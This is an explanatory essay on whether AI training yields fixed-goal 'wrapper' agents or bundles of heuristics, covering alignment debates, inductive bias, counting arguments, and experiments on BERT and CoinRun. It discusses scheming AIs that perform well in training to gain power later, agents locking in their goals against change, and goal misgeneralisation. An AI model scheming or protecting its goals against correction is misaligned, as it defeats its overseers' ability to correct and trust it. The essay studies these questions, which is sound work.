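The two also disagreed about whether an agent can improve by its own standards. Ruthenis thought this would take sophisticated skills, which the agent could acquire only by first getting better at what training rewards. The critic thought it happens early and in simple ways. A hungry baby reaches for a bottle, misses, and adjusts the next movement without waiting for a later reward. General skills are also useful for almost any goal. To win a race, an agent may have to build a fast boat, and thinking about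 races doesn't help it solve that problem. Getting better at building boats also helps it serve its other interests.

Ruthenis called this a crux. He said that if agents can quickly learn to improve by standards that training doesn't reward, he would have to rethink his account of how values form, probably in favour of shard theory. The critic later observed that the argument now covered only training in which every change to the agent comes from a reward at the end of an episode. Ruthenis agreed that he hadn't considered other kinds of training when he wrote the post. This is a serious restriction, because developers train language models to predict text before they reward them for anything.

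### A collection that acts like an optimiser

Suppose all the objections about gradual change succeed, and training produces a collection of shards. Ruthenis asked whether a collection that always steers towards R would act just like a wrapper that optimises R. If it acts differently, he argued, it must score worse than the wrapper. Training will then turn the collection into the wrapper, provided a series of small updates leads from one to the other.

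The last step doesn't follow. If the collection already does everything the wrapper would do, the two get the same score, so differences in reward can't lead training to replace one with the other. Something else would have to favour the wrapper, perhaps that it takes fewer numbers to encode. Ruthenis's question is a good argument for the claim about behaviour, at least in the training environments, but the claim about structure still depends on inductive bias.

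A commenter called interstice drew a similar distinction under nostalgebraist's post on wrapper-minds, suggesting that a mature civilisation might act as though it had one goal while consisting of many humanlike minds that had struck a bargain. Interstice compared this to classical physics, where applying Newton's laws from moment to moment gives the same path for a ball as finding the path that minimises a quantity called the action. Although the single optimiser and the civilisation could behave identically, interstice thought the optimiser would be more dangerous to build, because a small error in its goal could destroy everything of value, whereas the minds might still reach a good bargain if their initial design was slightly off.

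Ruthenis and his critic applied the distinction to an agent that had learned thousands of games and could win at a new one. Ruthenis thought it must contain something like a general idea of winning, from which it worked out a goal for each game. The critic thought a collection of learned associations would be enough. Such an agent, seeing armed players in red and blue, might try shooting at the other team because that had worked before. If the way to win was to stand still for 30 seconds, neither kind of agent could know this without trying things out.

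Their accounts of what goes on inside such an agent turned out to be similar, but they still disagreed about whether the thing that produces the goals contains a goal of its own. The critic's test case was an animal that eats, drinks, flees and mates, all of which generally help to spread its genes. If it learned that it could clone itself, it should change its whole way of life if what it wants is to spread its genes, but it would have no reason to care if what it wants is food, water, safety and mates.

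### Goals that make themselves permanent

Ruthenis's argument is about pressure from outside the agent. Rob Bensinger gave a different argument in reply to nostalgebraist's first post on the subject. He thought goals might well start out unstable and become more stable, for instance through the agent modifying itself, because stable optimisers are better at steering the future.

His example was Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or brainwash her other self. The two might also agree to become a single agent whose goal is a compromise between theirs, because otherwise they waste effort undoing each other's work, as when one keeps turning on a switch that the other keeps turning off.

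Suppose Alice's human and werewolf selves each have 10 units of effort and waste 4 of them undoing the other's work, leaving 6 for their own goal. If they merge, and the new Alice divides her effort equally between the two goals, each goal gets 10 units. The merged Alice maximises something like *wU*ₕ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᵥ, where *U*ₕ and *U*ᵥ are the human's and the werewolf's utility functions and *w* is a weight they have agreed on. If neither self can reopen the agreement, Alice has one fixed goal.

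Bensinger's argument partly answers nostalgebraist's complaint that the desire to protect a goal can't explain where the wrapper came from, because the argument doesn't assume a stable goal. He noted that an agent's selves at different times can all agree that stability would be best while disagreeing about whose goal to make permanent.

The argument assumes that each self has a goal about the long-term future and can plan for it. If werewolf-Alice only wants to run through the woods tonight, she has no reason to sign anything. If Alice is a bundle of habits that change with the moon, she may have no self that compares whole futures and finds the current arrangement wasteful. In effect, the argument starts with an agent that is already a wrapper for a day at a time and explains why it might become a permanent one. It does not explain how the agent came to be organised around a goal even for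 a day, which needs a separate explanation, such as Ruthenis's.

Not every goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. Someone who is unsure about morality may want her future self to follow better arguments than those she has heard, and would protect her ability to change her mind. A commenter in the same discussion mentioned *satisficers*, agents that accept any good enough result, as a possible exception to the idea that only maximisers leave themselves unchanged. A satisficer whose present design gives good enough results has no need to become a maximiser.

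### Values that admit new values

Quintin Pope, another commenter on that first post, thought an agent's existing values could give it good reason to adopt new ones. In his view, a learning system has something closer to a continuous spread of possible values than to a single goal or a short list of goals. This spread depends heavily on the situation and changes as the system encounters new ones.

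He described how the change might work in a person who has ordinary values such as "don't steal" and "be nice" and has to choose a charity. Her old values don't help much, so she considers classical utilitarianism, which tells her to do whatever produces the most happiness. This settles the question about charities, but it also applies to stealing and being nice, where it may overrule her old values. She therefore looks for cases where the new value conflicts with the old ones. Each time she finds one, she revises the new value, limits it to certain situations, or rejects it if neither works. She may end up with a version of utilitarianism that tells people to follow generally beneficial rules.

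Pope thought that any learning system capable of having values would probably develop something like this process. Much like Bensinger's, this is a conjecture based on what the process would be useful for, and Pope gave no experimental evidence for it. He also shared Bensinger's expectation of a kind of consistency. He expected that a system made up of sufficiently intelligent parts would settle on a policy that no part could improve for itself without making another worse off, and would then act as though it had a utility function.

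The two accounts differ over what stays the same. In Pope's account, the person looks for the new value that least disturbs her present values. Each addition changes those present values, so her aim isn't fixed. A long series of small, acceptable changes could leave her with values that her earlier self would have rejected. Bensinger's Alice would foresee this and might try to prevent it. Which of them is the better model of an AI depends on whether the AI can foresee such long-term changes when acting on its values, and whether those values would lead it to oppose them.

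Pope also doubted that wrappers are easy to make. Under nostalgebraist's later post, the commenter lc proposed a very short program that repeatedly queries an oracle for the action that will lead to the most paperclips, then performs it. Pope agreed that this would work for anyone who already had an oracle able to pursue any goal. But he thought that training a system to be good at pursuing many goals would by default produce a system that *has* many goals, and that it would be hard to replace them all with one. If he is right, that is a reason not to expect training alone to produce wrappers. It is less reassuring if an engineer has a capable system that does accept arbitrary goals and decides to put a loop like lc's around it.

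### People as evidence

Humans are the only known beings with human-level intelligence, and nostalgebraist argued that they aren't wrapper-minds. Their goals change, they often welcome the change, and they have still outstripped every other ape. If this description is right, the human example is enough to show that human abilities don't require a wrapper.

Some commenters disputed the description. One called tailcalled thought that human minds do have the wrapper structure, to a good approximation. Another, Shiroe, said that their own values never varied with their surroundings. Vladimir Nesov set out what he called the standard position, on which the complexity and change that nostalgebraist described are features of a complicated goal that people would arrive at if they could think everything through. On this view, a person has a fixed goal but doesn't yet know exactly what it is. (Nesov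 was explaining the disagreement more than taking this side. He later wrote that human values, as people express them, don't have the character of a wrapper-mind's goal, although he thought it would be a good idea for humans to build wrapper-minds eventually.)

A child who loved spaceships and grew up to be a physicist could be explained in three ways. Her final goal may have been replaced, perhaps more than once. She may always have wanted to understand the universe and kept finding better ways to do it. Or she may have had several interests from the start, with different surroundings bringing out different ones. The commenter quetzal_rainbow explained many changes in human values in roughly the second way, as changes in what people believe about their society or about what a better version of themselves would do. The commenter TurnTrout gave the third kind of explanation for a parent who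 claims to love a child unconditionally, then realises that they wouldn't love the child if a machine gave the child Napoleon's mind. On this account, the parent's love hasn't changed, but the parent has learned more about the conditions in which it operates.

Even a full record of her choices and everything she said about them might fit all three accounts. So her change of career can't establish that she lacks a fixed goal, and nostalgebraist needs other evidence that people aren't wrappers. People don't seem to apply one standard to everything they do, and they give up ambitions they once planned their lives around, but a sufficiently complicated fixed goal is also compatible with both observations.

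Defenders of a fixed goal have the same problem, and idealising the goal makes it worse. If we define a person's real goal as whatever she would want after perfect reflection, almost any life is compatible with some goal of that kind, so the definition does little to help us predict what she will do. It might not even pick out a single goal, because her conclusions could depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. She might become a utilitarian if she heard one argument first, and a monk if she heard another first. Even if reflection always led her to the same goal, it wouldn't follow that anything in her brain now represents that goal and uses it to choose her actions, as the wrapper claim requires.

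Ruthenis took a position between the two. He thought that humans aren't wrappers but have the machinery to act as wrappers for a while. Someone determined to earn their first million, or to prevent human extinction, can subordinate almost everything else to that goal, within the limits of willpower. He thought most people choose not to, partly because they value being changeable. On his account, human inconsistency is weak evidence about an AI that doesn't value being changeable.

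Human behaviour is also a poor test of Bensinger's argument, because people have only crude ways to keep their goals fixed. They take vows, sign contracts and avoid company that might tempt them. They also go to university, travel and read novels, sometimes in the hope of coming to care about new things. Both kinds of behaviour are common, but we can't tell from either whether people would mostly keep their goals or change them if they could edit them easily.

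## How inductive bias can favour one structure over another

Ruthenis and his critic agreed that quite different agents could do well in the same training. They disagreed about which of these agents training would tend to produce, and a longer record of successes would not have settled that. We can see why from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. For two hypotheses about an agent, it is

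odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the agent has a wrapper ÷ its probability if the agent runs on heuristics).

Suppose an observer thinks a courier robot is three times as likely to run on heuristics as to have the wrapper structure, so the odds on the wrapper are 1 to 3. On an ordinary day, the probability of a successful delivery is 0.99 under both hypotheses. Each success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1, and after a thousand more successes they are still 1 to 3.

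Then somebody leaves a pallet in a corridor that was always clear before. The observer expects a robot with a wrapper to find another way with probability 0.9, and one that runs on heuristics to do so with probability 0.1. If the robot finds another way, the odds become 9 times 1 to 3, which is 3 to 1. (This observer has forgotten about planners without a wrapper, which would also get round the pallet.)

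Two structures can both be able to produce a record but give it different probabilities. A hypothesis that allows many records has to spread its probability over all of them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this as an Occam's razor built into Bayes' rule, because it counts against flexible hypotheses even if the observer's prior doesn't. For example, a robot with one of four habits, chosen at random, at each of eight junctions has one chance in 4⁸ = 65,536 of getting them all right. A planner that heads for one of four doors at random has one chance in four. Eight perfect deliveries would multiply the odds in favour of the planner by 16,384.

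But nobody sells robots with random habits. If the makers kept correcting the robot until it made no mistakes, and habits are as easy to correct as goals, both kinds of robot end up perfect and the ratio is 1 again. So what we can infer from a robot's success depends on how it came to succeed.

The observer assumed starting odds of 1 to 3, and studying the inductive bias of the training process can justify that assumption. Suppose engineers train 400 robots in the same way, open them up, and find wrappers in 100 and heuristics in 300. Somebody who buys the 401st has good reason to start at 1 to 3. If the engineers have since changed the tasks or the size of the network, the buyer needs a further argument that the proportion will stay the same. The engineers also need a way to recognise a wrapper.

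### Why a learner needs a bias

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little we can conclude from observations alone. An object is *grue* if it is green and somebody observes it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that people first dig up in 2030 will be blue.

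"Grue" seems artificial to most people at first because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on which words you start with. He defined *bleen* as blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

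This leaves an observer without a neutral standard of simplicity, but a learning machine's design makes some concepts simpler for it to learn than others. A robot with a colour camera and no clock can't learn to head for grue doors. With a clock, it can, but it needs extra connections to combine the date with the colour. A robot whose sensors detected "grue" and "bleen" directly would need the extra connections to learn "green".

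In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why a program with no bias can only repeat what it has seen. If it keeps every yes-or-no rule that fits its examples and takes a vote among them on a new case, the vote is always a tie, because each rule that answers yes has a counterpart that answers no and agrees with it on every other case. The courier's 256 remaining policies split evenly over the four directions for the same reason.

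*No-free-lunch theorems* extend this to comparisons between learners. One of them, by David Wolpert, shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average over all possible yes-or-no problems, so a bias that helps on some problems does equal harm on others.

The no free lunch theorem averages over every possible problem with equal weight. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the theorem less relevant than it looks, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. At most one string of bits in 512, for instance, has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The data that people collect are much more compressible than that, and Goldblum and colleagues think neural networks favour such simple patterns. They turned tables of data, such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements,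 into pictures, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and could still guarantee better predictions than chance. Even untrained language models, with random weights, tended to continue number sequences in simple ways.

A bias towards simplicity can be good. But "go to the green door" and "go to the lamp" are about equally simple, and a simple policy can have a complicated mechanism behind it.

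### Where the bias comes from

A network's architecture determines which policies it can have and how many weights (adjustable numbers) each policy requires. A network that applies the same weights to every part of an image has to learn only once what a lamp looks like. A network without memory can't keep a new goal from one delivery to the next, so training can't turn it into the replaceable-goal planner unless the message stays in view.

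A network's initial weights also matter. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied these weights and kept everything else the same. Their networks learned yes-or-no functions of seven on-off inputs, training on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and being tested on the other 64. In one type of network, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias towards simple functions. Networks with the narrow range usually learned functions simpler than the correct one, while those with the wide range usually learned more complicated ones and made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple. Choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples was no better than guessing on the test inputs.

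A third source of bias is the *optimiser* in the machine-learning sense, the method that adjusts the weights. One such method, *guess-and-check*, draws all the weights at random until they fit the training data. Suppose each robot it draws is equally likely to be a habit robot with random habits or a planner whose goal is one of four doors, chosen at random. Among the robots that pass, planners will outnumber habit robots by 16,384 to 1. A method that corrects one wrong turn at a time could instead make every habit robot perfect in at most 24 corrections, because each of the eight junctions has only three wrong directions. The choice of method can therefore greatly change the mixture of robots we end up with, even when the starting mixture and the test are the same.

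The order of training can matter too. A robot that spends its first month in one building learns which turns to take there. If it then visits a new building only once a week, it makes few mistakes overall, so training puts little pressure on it to learn to plan. If it had visited a new building every day from the start, it might never have formed habits about which way to turn.

Finally, a language model learns to predict text before developers start to reward it. Much of this text is about people with aims, and later training can build on what the model has learned about them. This could make goal-directed behaviour easier to learn, but it doesn't obviously favour a fixed goal, because the text contains far more people who change their minds than single-minded villains from fiction.

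### Counting weight settings

A network may favour simple functions even if nobody designed it to. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis suggested that this is because simple functions correspond to more of the possible weight settings. On this account, a function's probability is the share of settings that compute it.

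We can check this by hand for a network with one unit and two on-off inputs. The unit starts with a number *b*, adds *w*₁ if the first input is on and *w*₂ if the second is on, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If each of the three numbers can only be 1 or −1, there are eight settings.

| *b* | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Neither on | Only second on | Only first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
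| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | yes | no | no | no |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | no | no | no | no |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | no | no | no | no |

Three settings always output no, so "always no" has a probability of 3/8. Five other functions have a probability of 1/8 each, and the remaining ten of the 16 possible functions have a probability of zero. Suppose training covers every case except the one with both inputs on, and the correct output is always no. Four settings fit the training data. Three of them output no in the untried case, and one outputs yes. If training is equally likely to end at any of the four, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "always no", even though both functions fit the data.

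*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* used the same method on a unit with seven inputs and tried all 2²⁴ (16,777,216) settings. For bigger networks, researchers have to sample settings at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled as many as ten billion settings for a network with two layers of 40 units, and found that every function that came up often had a short description. They estimated that the probabilities of different functions varied by a factor of about 10³⁹.

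They explained the pattern with a bound from information theory. If *K*(*f*) is the approximate length in bits of the shortest description of a function *f*, then

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra ten bits lowers the ceiling by a factor of 1,024. The bound applies when many settings compute the same function and the rule that takes settings to functions is itself simple. It doesn't prove that a network has a bias, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, only that any bias must stay under this ceiling. A particular simple function may also have a much smaller share than the ceiling allows.

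A bias towards simple functions can be too weak to help, because complicated functions are far more numerous. There are about a million descriptions of 20 bits and about a billion of 30. If ten extra bits make each function about a thousand times less likely, the two groups are equally likely overall. With a weaker bias, the complicated group is more likely overall. The bias in Mingard and colleagues' badly performing networks was too weak, even though the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, concludes that a successful network's bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

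### How closely training follows the count

These results are about random settings, but developers use gradient descent. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that gradient descent picks nearly evenly among the settings that fit the training data. The *volume hypothesis*, a version of this idea, holds that networks do well on new data mainly because settings that do so take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that fit the training data but fail on new data.

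One solution can fill a vastly larger volume of weight space than another. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) explain in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that if one solution tolerates changes twice as large as another in each of *N* weights, it fills 2^*N* times the volume. With 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Experimenters have trained networks on deliberately wrong labels and found that the resulting solutions have much smaller volumes, which would explain why ordinary training doesn't reach them.

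Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also found that networks that do badly on new data occupy smaller regions. They think training probably does not pick each setting with exactly the probability Bayes' rule would give it. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume, even if training favours some settings within it. Some popular optimisers learn faster than plain gradient descent but often do worse on new data. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these optimisers, by adjusting the step size for each weight, may partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their volume.

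*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares gradient descent with guess-and-check in a simplified model that learns a table of numbers as a product of several other tables. The paper proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data, but improves as the number of layers grows, until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well throughout. So even in this simple model, the volume hypothesis is right about some networks and wrong about others.

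Experiments on more ordinary networks had also disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments with unfavourable results used at most 32 training examples, while those with favourable results used many more. They estimated how accurately a typical setting that fit the training images perfectly would classify new ones. For one network trained on 30 handwritten digits, a typical setting got 28.5% of new digits right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

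The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead with 600 images. The networks had up to about 150,000 weights, each with only two possible values, so the trend may not hold for current language models. The count seems to explain a good part of what training finds, and the optimiser explains some of the rest.

### Two mechanisms for one function

Even if training followed the count exactly, we could not tell from a function's probability how a network computes it. Three of the one-unit network's eight settings make it always answer "no", so that function has a probability of 3/8. In one of these settings, both inputs push the total down. In the other two, one input pushes the total up, but not far enough to change the answer. We have to look at the settings to see that the 3/8 is made up of 1/8 for the first mechanism and 2/8 for the second.

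The table robot and the green-door planner also have the same policy in all 12 situations. A bias towards simple policies favours both equally, so it can't change the odds between them. To change the odds, we need a bias over weight settings or over circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out particular computations.

A structure that needs slightly fewer weights fixed can have a large advantage, because many more settings of the network contain it. Suppose a planner and a table would produce the same policy in a network of 1,000 weights, each with two possible values. The planner needs 600 weights at particular values and works whatever the others are, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain it. The table needs 610, so 2³⁹⁰ settings contain it. If there is only one way to build each, planners outnumber tables by 1,024 to 1.

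In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study this kind of difference in computer programs. They let the machine that runs a program misread its code with some probability, which makes the programs points in a continuous space. One of their example programs checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread a single symbol of its code, and 24 of these never change the answer on six short test strings if only one misreading occurs. Another program for the same task might be more easily broken by misreadings, and would then have fewer nearby versions that still work.

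A number *λ* measures this tolerance. The volume of nearby versions whose error is within *c* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *c^λ* as *c* gets small. If two programs give the same answers but one has *λ* = 2 and the other *λ* = 3, the first has about 100 times the volume of the second at *c* = 0.01 and about 1,000 times at *c* = 0.001. A Bayesian learner tolerates less error as it sees more data, so the program with *λ* = 2 becomes more probable relative to the other, even though the two always agree. The odds can change because each hypothesis includes the faulty versions around a program, and the data make those versions less probable.

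Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can distinguish between programs that make the same predictions. Their result doesn't show that gradient descent does the same in a neural network. Nobody has calculated whether a learner would favour a wrapper or a comparable bundle of heuristics, so the case for each still depends on less formal arguments.

### Is one goal the shorter description?

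The case for the wrapper is that one goal and a search routine can replace many rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner takes 5,000 bits to describe its map reader and search routine, plus 10 bits to name a door as its goal, while each heuristic takes 20 bits. The planner is then simpler than any set of more than 250 heuristics, and it is 990 bits simpler than a set of 300. If each extra bit halves the share of weight settings that produce a mechanism, 2⁹⁹⁰ times as many settings produce the planner as produce the 300 heuristics. The same search routine can also find the charging point, the key cupboard and the way round a pallet, so the robot doesn't need separate machinery for each.

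But this is an argument for sharing a search routine, which heuristics could also do, as Ruthenis's critic suggested. If a dozen heuristics call the routine, each with its own 10-bit destination, storing the destinations takes 110 bits more than storing a single goal, plus whatever the robot needs to decide which heuristic to use. A wrapper adds complexity too, because its loop has to direct every ability the robot has. Its goal must also stay the same while the rest of the network learns, and protecting the goal may take more weights than leaving it unprotected.

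The length of the goal's description also matters. "The green door" takes few bits to specify in a robot that already represents doors and colours, but a goal that refers to something the network doesn't represent could take far more than 10 bits.

Description length also ignores how much computation a planner needs when it runs, which worried one commenter on Ruthenis's post. A robot that looks ten moves ahead with four options at each move has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to consider. A good search routine can skip most of them, but a habit only has to produce one action. If training rewards quick decisions, or the network has little room for computation, training may favour habits even though they take longer to describe.

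Heuristics may also arrive first. A robot with half of its heuristics makes some of its deliveries, and each new heuristic earns it a little more reward. A map and a search routine help only once the robot has both. Gradient descent makes small changes that help immediately, so the robot may have learned many heuristics before any planner works. By then there may be few mistakes left for a planner to correct. A defender of the wrapper can reply that this depends on the tasks. In Ruthenis's varied environments the heuristics keep failing, which leaves mistakes for a planner to correct, and heuristics for navigating part of a building might become parts of that planner.

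### How much search fits into one pass

Many networks, including most large language models, send information through a fixed series of layers to produce each output. Each layer can do many things at once, but it depends on the results of the previous layer. Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs five to work out the result of one move. Without a shortcut, it can look at most 12 moves ahead, however many routes it considers in parallel.

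The argument from short descriptions is weaker for a network with no loop. A programmer can write a search step once and put it in a loop, but such a network needs a separate copy of the step in each group of layers that uses it, and training has to find every copy. A search routine that is short in a programming language may therefore take many weights in the network. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back through the same layers, can reuse one copy.

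Current language models get around much of this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so later words can depend on results that took all 60 layers to compute. A thousand words of reasoning allow up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence, using the same weights each time. The model can propose a plan, find a fault in it and try another, which gives it the loop that a single pass lacks.

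For these models, the limit on serial computation is no longer a strong argument against internal planning if we count the written text as part of the agent. The argument still applies to what a model can do between one word and the next. Long reasoning also takes time and costs money, so developers may reward short answers, which brings back some of the pressure towards heuristics. The loop doesn't need a fixed goal either, since a model can write down an aim at the start and abandon it halfway through.

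### Counting arguments

Some writers have tried to estimate what training will produce by counting the possibilities. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, they reason that the space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed schemers, AIs that do well in training because this will help them gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that does well without scheming needs a more specific motivation. There therefore seem to be more possible schemers than other AIs that would do well in training. A strict version of this argument compares the numbers directly. Carlsmith relied more on a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer, so we should take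 the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning gives wrong answers about neural networks in general. Far more functions fit the training data and then fail on new data than fit both, so counting would lead us to expect networks to fail on new data almost always. Such a count can mislead badly, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, where trained networks often did far better than a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data.

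One response was that people worked hard to make networks do well on new data, so the networks' success now doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. Nobody yet knows which techniques would prevent scheming. This supports the hazy version more than the strict one, because it gives us a reason to be cautious but no estimate of how likely scheming is.

Another response was that Belrose and Pope had refuted only the argument that counts functions or goals, and that we should count weight settings or programs instead. In the one-unit network, two functions fitted the three training cases. Counting functions gives odds of 1 to 1 on "always no", while counting settings gives 3 to 1. An argument that counts settings can explain why networks do well on new data, since the functions that do well have more settings.

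But the large number of possible goals matters much less when we count this way. Suppose that each extra bit in a program's description halves its share of the settings, and that describing a schemer takes 20 bits, plus 15 more to specify which of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 long-term goals it has. Each schemer then has a share of 2⁻³⁵, and together they have 2¹⁵ × 2⁻³⁵ = 2⁻²⁰. The number of goals cancels out because doubling it adds one bit to each schemer's description, which halves each schemer's share.

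The comparison then depends on the length of the other design. If an AI that simply wants what its makers intended takes 30 bits to describe, schemers have 1,024 times its share, but if it takes 10 bits, it has 1,024 times theirs. A count of wrappers and bundles of heuristics would also depend on their lengths, which nobody has measured in a real network.

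## What experiments show about the biases of trained networks

Even without such measurements, researchers can train networks until all of them do well on the same tasks, then test them on cases where the possible solutions give different answers.

### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of a small classifier on top.

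On new examples of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average, and the 9,815 examples included 526 that every copy got wrong.

A network can do well in training by assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the other's words. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where this shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, well below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

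Their explanation is that many weight settings fit the training data about equally well, and the network's bias is too weak to favour one of them, so the outcome depends on accidents of training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports the later finding that, among the same 100 copies, those that used syntax and those that mostly ignored word order lie in separate low-error regions of the space of weight settings. If so, further training of the same kind may not turn one sort into the other.

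When a network is trained repeatedly, some of the variation between runs comes from the chance selection of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation would remain. A range from 0% to 66% is much too wide to be explained by the selection of test examples.

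So the same network architecture, pretraining and data can lead to different solutions, but they don't always. On sentences in the passive, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", almost every copy took the shortcut, and the best of them was right only 4% of the time. McCoy and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with six types of network, each trained 100 times on examples that fitted two rules. Some types learned the same rule nearly every time, while others varied from run to run. A network architecture may therefore lead to consistent solutions in one case and varying solutions in another, and you can't tell which from a single run.

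These networks classify sentences and don't pursue goals, so they are evidence about control structure only by analogy. If a change of random seed can determine whether a network uses word order, it might also determine whether an agent plans. Even the copies that did well on the swaps may have used a better shortcut.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of test to agents. They studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. If an agent instead falls into a pit because the level looks unfamiliar, that is a failure of capability.

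A well-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. The agents were ordinary networks whose only input was the pixels on the screen.

| Task | What earned the reward | What went with it in training | What the agent did when the two came apart |
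|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reaching the coin | the right-hand end of the level | usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | reaching the cheese | the top right corner | went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | reaching the line | both its colour and its shape | chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | opening chests with keys | collecting keys, which were scarce | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

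An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin may therefore have hardly guided the standard agent.

More varied training reduced the problem, but less readily in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more randomness reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere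 in quite a large region near the corner.

This somewhat supports Ruthenis's view that variety removes wrong goals. But the levels already varied before anyone moved the coin, because a program generated each one afresh. The agent learned to handle new obstacles from that variety, while the coin stayed at the end of every level. Designers have to vary whatever distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one, so they have to suspect the wrong goal beforehand.

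### Did it want to go right?

We can predict most of what the CoinRun agent does by saying that it wants to go right, and about as much by supposing that it follows the heuristic "keep going right, and jump when something is in the way". The two explanations predict different behaviour in a level where the only route to the right-hand end begins by going left. An agent that plans a route to the end would turn back, while one that follows the heuristic would keep pushing against the obstacle. *CoinRun* describes a situation in which the standard agent stays stuck and another agent goes back for the coin. This fits the heuristic, though a poor planner could get stuck too.

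Langosco and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. Their training method uses two connected parts, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps to train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Yet all 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and carried on to the right.

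Inside the agent, the critic, which evaluates situations, assigned its highest value to the wall. Anyone who took the wall to be the agent's goal on that basis would have predicted that the agent would stop there. Its actual behaviour fits "keep going right" better than it fits any destination in the level. The actor could still represent a goal somewhere, but the high value the critic assigned to the wall wasn't directing the actor's moves.

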